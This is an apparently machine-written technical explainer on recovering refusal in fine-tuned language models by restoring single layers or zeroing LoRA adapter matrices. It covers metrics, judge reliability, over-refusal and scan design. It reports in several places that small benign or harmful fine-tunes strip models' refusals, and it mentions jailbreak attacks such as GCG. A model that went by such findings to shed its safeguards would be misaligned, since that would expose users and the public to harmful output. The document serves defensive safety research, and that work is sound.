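# Restoring single layers or LoRA adapters to recover refusal after fine-tuning

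## How fine-tuning weakens refusal and what restoring a layer means

Layer restoration is a way of repairing a language model that has lost part of its safety training. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in its neural network. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. When other people fine-tune such a model, training it further on their own data to improve its coding or customer service, for example, its refusals often weaken even if nothing in the new data is harmful. Restoration puts the old weights back in one part of the network, usually a single layer, and keeps the new weights everywhere else. The aim is to recover refusal without losing the new skill.

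The repair uses two saved copies of the model. The aligned checkpoint is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned checkpoint is the model afterwards. The update is the fine-tuned weights minus the aligned weights, and restoring a layer means deleting that layer's part of the update.

### Layers, modules and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of research on how these networks work, describes them as an embedding, a stack of residual blocks and an unembedding. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The blocks change that vector step by step, and the unembedding turns the result into a prediction of the next token. Work on restoration calls each block a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers.

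Each layer contains an attention module and then an MLP module (for multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between token positions, so that the vector for a pronoun can take in something from the noun it stands for. The MLP works on the vector at each position separately. Both take their input from a running total, the residual stream, and add their result back to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

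The weights are stored in matrices that multiply these vectors. Attention has four, for query, key, value and output. The MLP has two in older designs and three (up, gate and down) in Llama and Qwen models. Researchers also call a single matrix a "module". A 32-layer model with seven matrices per layer has 224 of them that could be restored individually.

Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a layer from the aligned checkpoint fits into the fine-tuned one without adjustment. The vectors have the same length, so the network runs, but one has to measure how well it runs.

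### Refusal training and fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained on large text collections has no particular tendency to refuse. It learns to refuse in a later stage of training, and *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on written examples of good answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answers human raters preferred. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Constitutional AI uses feedback based on a written set of principles.

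Fine-tuning for a new task works the same way, adjusting the weights slightly for each example to make the desired answer more probable. If the examples are recipes or bug fixes, the objective doesn't reward keeping the old refusals, so the weights that produce them can drift.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight drift. The common cheaper alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced because storing a complete new copy of a very large model for every task is expensive. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the algebra in its now standard form:

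ΔW = (α/r) · B · A

y = W₀x + (α/r) · B(Ax)

Here x is the matrix's input vector and y is its output vector. If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The constant α sets the strength of the adapter; with r = 16 and α = 32, a common choice, the factor in front is 2. Because the rank r is small, B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W₀. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 together, less than 1% of that.

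LoRA initializes B to zero and A to random values, so their product BA is zero before the first training step. A LoRA run on an aligned checkpoint therefore starts from exactly that checkpoint, and BA contains every change the run makes.

### Restoration as arithmetic

The fine-tuned weights of layer k are Wₖ + ΔWₖ, where Wₖ comes from the aligned checkpoint and ΔWₖ is the update from fine-tuning. Restoring layer k sets ΔWₖ to zero and leaves the updates to all other layers in place.

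When a LoRA adapter is still in its own file, restoring a layer is exact and takes almost no compute. Setting the layer's B matrices to zero, or skipping its adapters when loading the model, leaves only the frozen W₀. No second model is needed because W₀ already holds the aligned weights. Many people merge the adapter before deployment, computing W₀ + (α/r)BA once and storing the sum so that the model runs at full speed. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the same product recovers W₀. This works for anyone who kept the adapter file, apart from small rounding errors if the merged weights are in a low-precision format. Someone who has only the merged weights cannot tell from them which part was original.

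After full fine-tuning, the checkpoint contains only the sum Wₖ + ΔWₖ, not the two terms separately. Restoring layer k therefore requires copying it from the exact aligned checkpoint that the fine-tuning started from. Full fine-tuning may also change the embedding and unembedding, which belong to no layer, so restoring every layer would still leave those changes in place.

What restoring a layer means also depends on which matrices the adapter covers. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) attaches adapters only to the query and value matrices. Restoring layer 20 of a model trained that way resets two of the layer's seven matrices and leaves the MLP as it was, since fine-tuning never changed it. Restoring the same layer of a fully fine-tuned model is a much bigger intervention.

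Restoring a layer returns its weights exactly to their aligned values, but its output will usually still differ from what it was in the aligned checkpoint, because its input comes from fine-tuned layers below. The fine-tuned layers above then process that output further. The weight arithmetic therefore can't predict how much refusal will return, except when every changed weight is reset, which recovers the aligned model with its refusals and without the new skill. Restoring a single layer assumes that much of the lost refusal depends on that layer's update and that most of the new skill does not.

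### How little training does the damage

Aliev and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues (2023) with first showing that fine-tuning an aligned model compromises its safety even when the data are benign. Later work has mainly shown more precisely how little fine-tuning is needed.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. They started from three versions of each model, the stock version and two with extra refusal training, one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000. They measured attack success, which is the share of harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark that get an answer a judge model labels unsafe. The smallest run went through 100 harmless examples five times in batches of 20, for a total of 25 weight updates. The table shows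 attack success in per cent, averaged over two random seeds.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stock | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, stock | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
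| Qwen, 256 extra | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Extra refusal training reduced attack success to zero before fine-tuning but gave little protection afterwards. The highest attack success rate in the table, 85.7%, came from a model that started at zero. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly, another harmless instruction set, also raised attack success, to between 64.5% and 79.6%. Careful selection of the data helps only somewhat. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembles that of openly harmful training data, then trained the Llama models on the 100 examples that resembled it least. Attack success was still between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples.

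The full fine-tuning results need care because the same runs also hurt the models in other ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns about 25%, the stock Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Few people would bother to repair a model in that last condition. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples looks like a much better case for restoration, because MMLU held at 65.3% while attack success rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. The LoRA figures at 100 examples are low, so the 85.7% should not be taken as typical of what an ordinary user will see.

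Other groups that trained adapters on harmless data report damage in the middle of this range. Bach and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on the 15,000 examples in Dolly, then measured the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, a different set of harmful prompts. The rate rose from 1.4% to 25.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0% to 24.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0% to 21.4% on the older Llama-2-7B. Aliev and colleagues found rates of 19% to 31% in the fine-tuned Qwen2 and Llama-3 models they used to test their own repair. These studies use different prompts and judges, so differences of a few points between them mean little, but refusal fell well below its starting level in all of them.

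### Signs that the damage is repairable

Several measurements suggest that fine-tuning does not erase a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it did, restoring a single layer would be unlikely to recover refusal.

The simplest involves no change to the weights at all. Guo and colleagues took their damaged Llama models and forced each answer to begin with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success dropped from 85.70% to 34.85% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the one with 10,000. A two-word opening carries no knowledge about weapons or fraud. Guo and colleagues conclude that the internal representations relevant to safety are intact and that fine-tuning has disrupted the route from them to a refusal. (Retraining on a handful of safety examples also works, and competes with restoration as a repair.)

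At least part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. Text that starts with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, whatever the question was, and a model could have learned this from ordinary prose. Testing the same prefix on harmless prompts would help separate the two explanations. If the model refused those too, the effect of the prefix would reflect a habit of phrasing more than a surviving sense of harm. Guo and colleagues do not report that control. In the first of their two models, about a third of the harmful prompts got an unsafe answer even after the apology.

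Bach and colleagues measured loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, on a set of harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two lists. The correlation was above 0.99 in four of six models, and 0.77 and 0.80 in the other two. For harmless instructions it ranged from about zero to 0.55. They infer that safety behaviour has shifted to less influential regions of the weights rather than vanished. The evidence seems too weak to support this. A correlation stays the same if every value in one list falls by the same amount, so it can be nearly perfect even when all the harmful text has become more probable. A high correlation can also accompany lost refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.994, but its share of harmful answers rose from zero to about a quarter.

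The most direct test comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned on much harsher content, 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which cut refusal from above 90% to almost zero in six models. Before fine-tuning, they had fitted a probe on each aligned checkpoint. The probe is a simple linear classifier that reads the residual stream at the last token of a prompt and scores how harmful the prompt is. They then applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model at four depths, over three training runs per model.

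After fine-tuning, the probe still largely ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one with a probability between 0.750 and 0.995, where 0.5 would be chance. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached about 0.84, and the probe beat it in 67 of 72 cases. But with the cut-off that had worked on the aligned checkpoint, the probe's accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 cases, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction. The ranking survived training on openly harmful data, so it probably also survives harmless fine-tuning, which is gentler. Lee and colleagues tried the probe on one harmlessly fine-tuned Llama model, as a control for a method of resetting the cut-off with harmless prompts alone. Resetting raised average accuracy from about 60% to 71%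 on the attacked Llama models but lowered it by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points on the harmlessly trained one, which would be consistent with a smaller shift in that model's scores.

As a control, they also examined the base versions of three of the six models, which never went through alignment training. Probes fitted on those base models separated the same prompts with scores of 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. So nearly all of the ability to tell the prompts apart existed before alignment training, and a network can have it without refusing anything. Finding this ability in a damaged model shows that something refusal depends on is still present, but it is not evidence that any of the refusal training survives. If Guo and colleagues are right that such training mainly builds the link from recognising harm to declining, then a restored layer has to bring back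 that link, and the aligned checkpoint still contains the undamaged weights for it.

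## Measuring refusal, harm and capability before restoring anything

Whether a restored layer has reconnected recognising harm to declining shows only in the model's answers, and one score can't describe those. A model can stop refusing and still give harmless answers. It can also refuse everything, or produce gibberish that a classifier mistakes for dangerous advice. Six measurements cover these cases:

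- the refusal rate on harmful prompts
- the share of answers to those prompts that a classifier judges unsafe
- over-refusal, the refusal rate on harmless prompts
- the coherence of the text
- accuracy on the fine-tuned task
- general capability

It makes sense to take all six measurements on both the aligned and the fine-tuned checkpoint before restoring any layer. Comparing them shows what fine-tuning made worse and what it improved, and sometimes the damage is too small to be worth repairing.

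### What the test sets contain

| Test set | Contents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 blunt harmful instructions, such as one to write a program that steals company data | Subtle or disguised requests |
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful requests in 11 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies | Differences between categories, with only 30 prompts in each |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests with labels for topic and type | Poor financial, legal or medical advice |
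| DirectHarm4 | 400 direct harmful instructions in four categories | Harm outside those four categories |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous ("How do I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe counterparts | Over-refusal in longer, practical tasks |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Whether the model can still write a coherent answer |

The first four contain no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every message would get a perfect score on each. AdvBench is especially easy to pass for the wrong reason, because a repaired model could do very well by reacting to alarming words alone. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only word frequencies separates AdvBench's prompts from Alpaca's everyday instructions with a score of 0.992, where 0.5 is chance.

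Testing a model on two sets of harmful prompts is safer than testing it on one. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The final model gave fewer unsafe answers than the original on the harmful prompts of SORRY-Bench but more on a harmful subset of BeaverTails, so someone who used only SORRY-Bench would conclude that there was nothing to repair.

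MMLU is useful for catching severe damage, but it can't replace a test of the new skill. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared five defences on a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on GSM8K. MMLU scores stayed between 61.7% and 63.2% under all five, while GSM8K accuracy ranged from 74.2% to 78.5%.

The settings also need to be held constant, because small changes in them can look like a repair. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. A model with a restored layer therefore has to be compared with the exact fine-tuned checkpoint that received the layer. Fraser and colleagues also got different scores from repeated runs of a single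 model at temperature 0.7, which makes the choice of each word partly random. Temperature zero removes most of that variation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that changing the system prompt mainly alters how readily a model refuses any request, and has less effect on how well its refusals separate safe requests from unsafe ones.

### Refusal and harmlessness need separate scores

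Refusal and harm need separate scores, because an answer that a classifier rates safe may not be a refusal. Lee and colleagues had both scores for 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. Their refusal scorer checks the first 400 characters for fixed phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Their harm scorer is Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to label a prompt and its answer as safe or unsafe. The scores conflicted on 9,653 answers (10.6%). In 8,917 of those, about 92%, Llama Guard rated the answer safe although it matched no refusal phrase. The other 736 matched a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

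Many of the safe non-refusals are odd. When asked to create a program that steals data from a company, one damaged Llama model repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical." This response doesn't help an attacker, but the aligned checkpoint didn't behave this way. In the most extreme case, a Qwen2.5-14B model whose training could change only the last layer, the explicit refusal rate was between 7% and 10% and the unsafe rate was between 0% and 3%. Estimating refusal by subtracting the unsafe rate from 100% would have given 97% or more.

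In a layer scan, the refusal score is closer than the unsafe rate to what restoration is meant to bring back. If restoring a layer lowers the unsafe rate without raising the refusal score, it has not recovered refusal, but it may still be worth doing because the unsafe rate is closer to what users and the public care about.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects phrase matching as a way to detect refusals because it handles soft refusals and partial help badly, and uses two judge models from different families instead. Judge models also need to be checked on such borderline answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) first used a standard refusal judge, which counted partial refusals as full ones, including answers that declined and then gave general information about the harmful topic. A different judge model with a rewritten prompt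 agreed much better with the researchers' own reading of the answers.

### How reliable the judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most alarming figures. It compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. However, most of the answers came from jailbreak attacks, which often produce distorted text, and people labelled only answers that another judge had called harmful. The sample therefore contained few obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. The judges are probably a good deal more accurate on a scan's plain prompts.

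A judge can overcount unsafe answers. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels in a small check of 500 answers. The judge wrongly marked 43 answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones, so its unsafe rate was 45%, against 37% for the human labels. All 43 wrongly marked answers opened with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention.

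Style alone can cause errors in the other direction. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it misses, by up to 0.24. This is a particular problem for layer scans because restoring a layer can change how the model writes, so the judge's errors can differ between candidates and distort the ranking of layers. The ranking may survive if the judge makes the same mistakes on every candidate.

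High agreement between refusal labels can also mean little when refusals are rare. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in six languages. On a set covering advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, the Gemma judge gave matching refusal labels 99.89% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.00. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so a judge that labelled every answer a non-refusal would have done as well. On prompts about violence and crime, the six judges' chance-corrected agreement was 0.86 to 0.99 for refusal and 0.37 to 0.80 for safety, so the refusal label seems more consistent, at least for overt harm.

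Rescoring the same answers with a different judge takes little work and shows how much a result depends on the judge. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared its main judge of harmful compliance with three others on 467 answers. The others agreed with it on 85% to 91% of individual labels, but the defended model's measured compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% under all four. A large effect can still show up despite that much disagreement, but a lead of two or three points for one layer over another may not, so the leading candidates are worth scoring with a second judge and having a person read the answers on which the scorers disagree.

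### Coherence

A safety judge can misclassify incoherent answers as unsafe. When Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some of the models began answering harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe. The harmfulness rate of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. SafeLoRA, a repair that edits the adapter after training, reduced the rate to as little as 4.5%. It also made the answers more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain probably came from the model writing sentences again. MMLU might not have revealed the problem, since its questions require only a letter as an answer.

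Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, as it does with garbled words. Lee and colleagues count a refusal only if its perplexity under the aligned checkpoint is below 50. A model stuck repeating one apology can still pass this test, because repetition is predictable. They therefore ran a stricter version that also requires at least 70% of the three-word sequences in an answer to be distinct.

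### Over-refusal

One of the repairs that Lee and colleagues tried on a Qwen model raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts to 98%, against 99% for the aligned checkpoint. But the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the aligned checkpoint refused none of them. Testing only on harmful prompts would miss this failure. The repair added a "refusal direction" to the model's internal states while it ran and left the weights alone, so the result doesn't show how often restoring a layer causes the same problem.

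The refusal rate on harmful prompts also cannot predict over-refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) removed a single direction from the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, which cut refusal of harmful prompts from 68% to 20% but reduced over-refusal by less. Their over-refusal prompts are ordinary tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas, and the pattern of internal states behind these mistaken refusals differed from task to task. XSTest contains few prompts of this kind, so a customer-service or medical model also needs testing on harmless prompts from its own field.

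Recent work on repairing selected layers does not always measure over-refusal. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports only a Llama Guard harmful score and accuracy on the fine-tuned task. Its average harmful score is 0.08%, compared with 1.60% for ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The method is designed to apply its repair only to malicious prompts, which should limit over-refusal, and task accuracy held up. But the default task is classifying the sentiment of film reviews, few of which look like dangerous requests, so accuracy on it is a weak test of over-refusal.

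Fine-tuning that weakens refusal usually lowers over-refusal too. Lee and colleagues found that 12 models refused an average of 3.5% of XSTest's safe prompts before being attacked and 0% afterward. Restoring refusal will therefore probably raise over-refusal somewhat, so the fair comparison is with the aligned checkpoint.

### Recovery fraction and task retention

Two ratios put layers on a common scale:

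recovery fraction = (restored refusal − fine-tuned refusal) / (aligned refusal − fine-tuned refusal)

task retention = (restored accuracy − aligned accuracy) / (fine-tuned accuracy − aligned accuracy)

The first formula gives 0 if restoration brings back no refusal and 1 if it brings back all that was lost. The second gives 0 if none of the gain on the new task remains and 1 if all of it does. Unsafe rates can replace refusal rates in the first formula, although the result will usually differ.

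Take an invented model and two candidate layers:

| | Refusal | Task accuracy | Over-refusal | Recovery fraction | Task retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned checkpoint | 95% | 60% | 4% | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 55% | 80% | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 12 restored | 91% | 68% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Layer 20 restored | 79% | 79% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.95 |

For layer 12, the recovery fraction is (91 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 0.90 and task retention is (68 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.40. Restoring layer 12 therefore recovers more safety than restoring layer 20 but retains less of the task gain. Real repairs can differ more. In the GSM8K comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, the RESTA method recovers 0.96 of the lost safety on DirectHarm4 and retains 0.09 of the gain in maths, while SafeLoRA recovers 0.78 and retains 0.92.

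The recovery fraction becomes unstable when little refusal was lost, because the denominator is then close to zero. Djuhera and colleagues also trained Qwen-2-7B on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and its unsafe rate on HEx-PHI rose only from 11.5% to 13.2%. This 1.7-point loss amounts to five or six prompts, so a single changed answer moves the recovery fraction by almost 0.2. SafeLoRA's recovery fraction is −0.76 on HEx-PHI but 0.83 on DirectHarm4, where the same model had lost 7.8 points. With 100 prompts and a loss of 20 points, one answer would move the fraction by 0.05, which is tolerable. For smaller losses, it is better to report the change in percentage points. Lee and colleagues left Mistral-7B out of their study because it refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench prompts before any attack, so it had hardly any refusal to lose.

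Task retention depends heavily on how the task is scored. Lee and colleagues found that, after one weight repair, nine models kept 98% of their task gain when scored on the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% when scored on the overlap between those references and the answers they wrote themselves. A score on the model's own answers is the better choice if people will use the model to write answers.

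### Setting a pass mark in advance

Researchers should set the criterion for success before scanning the layers, because with 32 layers and six measurements, someone who sees the results first can nearly always find a criterion that one of the layers meets. The criterion needs to specify a minimum recovery of refusal, a maximum loss of task accuracy and a maximum rate of over-refusal.

Lee and colleagues set such thresholds for a different weight repair. Refusal must reach 80% of the aligned rate, over-refusal may rise by at most 10 percentage points, and the task score must still beat the aligned checkpoint's. In the invented example, with accuracy as the task score, restoring either layer would pass. Layer 20 passes because the refusal threshold is only 76%, although restoring it recovers just 0.60 of the lost refusal. Layer 12 passes even though restoring it removes more than half of the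 new skill. The refusal threshold works in their study because the attacks had cut refusal almost to zero, which makes 80% of the aligned rate nearly the same as a recovery fraction of 0.8. After milder damage the two measures differ widely, and a model whose refusal rate had fallen from 95% to 80% would meet the refusal threshold without any repair.

For harmless fine-tuning, a minimum recovery fraction is the better target. The limit on lost accuracy can be set as a non-inferiority margin, which in medical trials is the largest loss one is willing to accept in exchange for some other benefit. The loss should stay within the margin even after allowing for sampling error. The margin must also be much smaller than the gain from fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 4.4 points on GSM8K in the experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, so with a 5-point margin the aligned checkpoint would have passed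 without any fine-tuning.

The over-refusal ceiling on XSTest can be the aligned checkpoint's rate plus a few points. The ceiling on ordinary prompts can be stricter, because the aligned checkpoint refuses almost none of them. Suppose the thresholds for the invented model are a recovery of at least 0.8, an accuracy loss of at most 2 points and a rise in over-refusal of at most 3 points. Layer 12 fails because it loses 12 points of accuracy, and layer 20 fails because it recovers too little. No single layer meets all three thresholds, and loosening them after seeing the results would hide that.

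## Running a single-layer scan

A single-layer scan is a short loop. Restore one layer, take the measurements, put the fine-tuned weights back, and go on to the next layer. For a model with 32 layers, numbered from 0, the whole procedure is:

```
measure the aligned checkpoint
measure the fine-tuned checkpoint
load the fine-tuned checkpoint
for k = 0 to 31:
    save the current weights of layer k
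    if the update is a LoRA adapter:
        set every B matrix in layer k to zero
    otherwise:
        copy layer k from the aligned checkpoint
    measure
    put the saved weights back
measure again
```

When the program copies whole layers, it can read them from disk one at a time, so it never has to hold both models in memory. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million parameters, which take up 436 megabytes at two bytes each. The program should copy everything in the layer, including the small normalisation weights that rescale the vectors before each module.

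It is easy to forget to put the fine-tuned weights back after testing each layer. The program then restores layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, then layers 0 to 2, until every layer has its aligned weights. Refusal tends to rise as more layers are restored, so the last layers misleadingly look like the best ones to restore. The final measurement reveals the mistake, because at temperature zero its scores should match the fine-tuned checkpoint's on almost every answer.

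### A documented example

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, describe this kind of loop in enough detail to copy, although they were not studying refusal and removed the updates from six layers at a time. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it, and then trained oracles on the internal states of those copies. The oracles became worse at naming the secret word, even though it had been present throughout their training. In the clearest setting, they named it 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model's states.

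Each oracle is itself Qwen3-8B with a LoRA adapter on all seven matrices in each of the 36 layers. To find which part of the adapter was responsible, Bersia and Gaintseva set the B matrices to zero in one range of layers at a time, restoring them before testing the next range. For each range, they recorded the probability that the oracle gave to the secret word over 20 examples. They also measured the oracle with its adapter intact and with the whole adapter switched off. The table shows the range across five oracles, with each probability given as a multiple of the intact oracle's.

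| Layers with the adapter removed | Probability of the secret word, relative to the intact oracle |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–11 | 0.54–0.69 |
| 12–17 | 1.17–2.71 |
| 18–23 | 1.53–2.97 |
| 24–29 | 1.06–1.45 |
| 30–35 | 0.77–1.07 |
| All | close to 0 |

As in a fine-tuning run that weakens refusal, the same training produced a useful skill and an unwanted side effect. The oracle seems to need the adapter's earliest layers to read internal states, while the side effect depends more on the middle layers. The recovery is smaller than the multiples make it sound. The highest multiple, 2.97, is a rise in probability from 0.126 to about 0.37.

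Bersia and Gaintseva ran this test only on each oracle's own secret word. Removing layers 18 to 23 may have made the oracles better at reading every word, in which case the result is weak evidence about the blind spot in particular. Or it may have made them worse at reading the other words, which the table doesn't show. A refusal scan that doesn't measure task retention has the same weakness.

The bottom row differs in a refusal scan, because restoring everything brings refusal back. Switching off the oracle's whole adapter left it unable to read internal states, so the probability collapsed.

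### Where the method comes from

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced layer resetting for image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They trained a network, reset only one layer to its initial random weights, and measured the error without retraining. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it ruined the network and "ambient" if resetting it made almost no difference. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network trained on photographs, resetting one block of layers raised the error rate from 31.74% to 32.42% on average, excluding the first block in each main stage.

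The digit network also shows why the restored weights should come from the actual start of the run. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer replaced any one layer's weights with new random ones, drawn in the same way as the originals, accuracy fell to chance, even though the layer's own starting weights, which were just as random, still worked with the rest of the network. The contrast may be milder in a language model, whose aligned weights are far from random, but it is a reason not to take a layer from a different release of the same chat model.

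The distance a layer's weights had moved in training did not obviously predict the effect of resetting them. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applied the same test to agents trained by trial and error, describes a clearer case in convolutional image classifiers, where the later layers tended to change a lot, yet the networks tolerated having them reset to weights from very early in training. Scanning only the layers with the largest updates to save time would therefore be risky.

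Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset layers to measure how much performance fell. The purpose of a refusal scan is to find a layer whose reset raises refusal without affecting the skill learned in fine-tuning. In Zhang et al.'s terms, that layer's update should be ambient for the task and critical for the damage to refusal.

Nobody seems to have published a scan that restores one layer's weights at a time after fine-tuning and measures refusal. The nearest studies modify layers without restoring their old weights. In their work on SLDR, Zhang and colleagues scale layers and record whether strengthening each one raises or lowers refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) edits a single layer's weights to strengthen its output along the base model's refusal direction, which is the difference between that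 model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts.

In one of their tests, on a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data, the choice of layer made a large difference. Before the edit, GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, succeeded 31% of the time. Editing the layer where they had found the refusal direction in the aligned base model reduced this to 20%, while making the same edit in the layer where they found the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction reduced it to 4%. So the best layer to repair may not be the one identified in the base model. But the comparison covers only two layers of one model, and that model already refused all 100 plain harmful prompts before the edit, so it had no lost refusals of such prompts to recover.

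### The reverse scan

The reverse scan starts from the aligned checkpoint and puts in one fine-tuned layer at a time. With a LoRA adapter, this means zeroing the B matrices in every layer except one. The forward scan tests whether undoing a layer's update is enough to repair the model. The reverse scan tests whether that update is enough to damage it, and the result can go on a similar scale:

damage fraction = (aligned refusal − refusal with only layer k fine-tuned) / (aligned refusal − fine-tuned refusal)

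One might expect both scans to pick out the same layers. They do if the effects of the layers simply add up, but each layer works on what the layers below have produced, so the effects often won't add up. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers refusal from 95% to 55% and that only the updates to layers 12 and 14 matter. Here are three ways in which the damage could arise:

| | Neither layer fine-tuned | Only layer 12 | Only layer 14 | Both |
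|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 95% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Either update is enough | 95% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Both updates are needed | 95% | 95% | 95% | 55% |

In this example, fine-tuning changed only layers 12 and 14. If either update alone is enough to remove refusal, restoring one layer repairs nothing, because the other is still fine-tuned. Someone who ran only the forward scan, which restores one layer at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither layer matters. If it takes both updates to remove refusal, restoring either layer repairs the model completely. The reverse scan, which puts one fine-tuned layer at a time into the original model, would then show no damage.

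The sum of all the layers' recovery fractions roughly indicates which case applies. It is 1 if the effects are additive, 0 if either update is enough and 2 if both are needed. The indication is rough because any error in the fine-tuned checkpoint's refusal rate enters the sum once per layer, or 32 times for a 32-layer model.

The forward scan matters more for choosing a repair because it measures the model that people would use. The reverse scan is mainly useful when the forward scan finds nothing. If it shows that several layers each do serious damage alone, a repair probably has to restore them together.

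Lee and colleagues ran a comparable two-way test on a Llama model with activation patching, which copies internal states between models without changing the weights. They found the same region in both directions. This doesn't show that two weight scans would give matching results, because a copied state already contains the effects of all the layers below it.

### Controls

Two controls check that the program works. The first saves the fine-tuned weights and puts them back unchanged, which should reproduce the fine-tuned checkpoint's scores. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check for activation patching by copying a model's own state back into itself. The second restores every layer, which should reproduce the aligned checkpoint's scores. If the model refuses less than the aligned checkpoint did, the "aligned" weights may come from the wrong checkpoint, or fine-tuning may have changed something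 outside the layers, such as the embedding.

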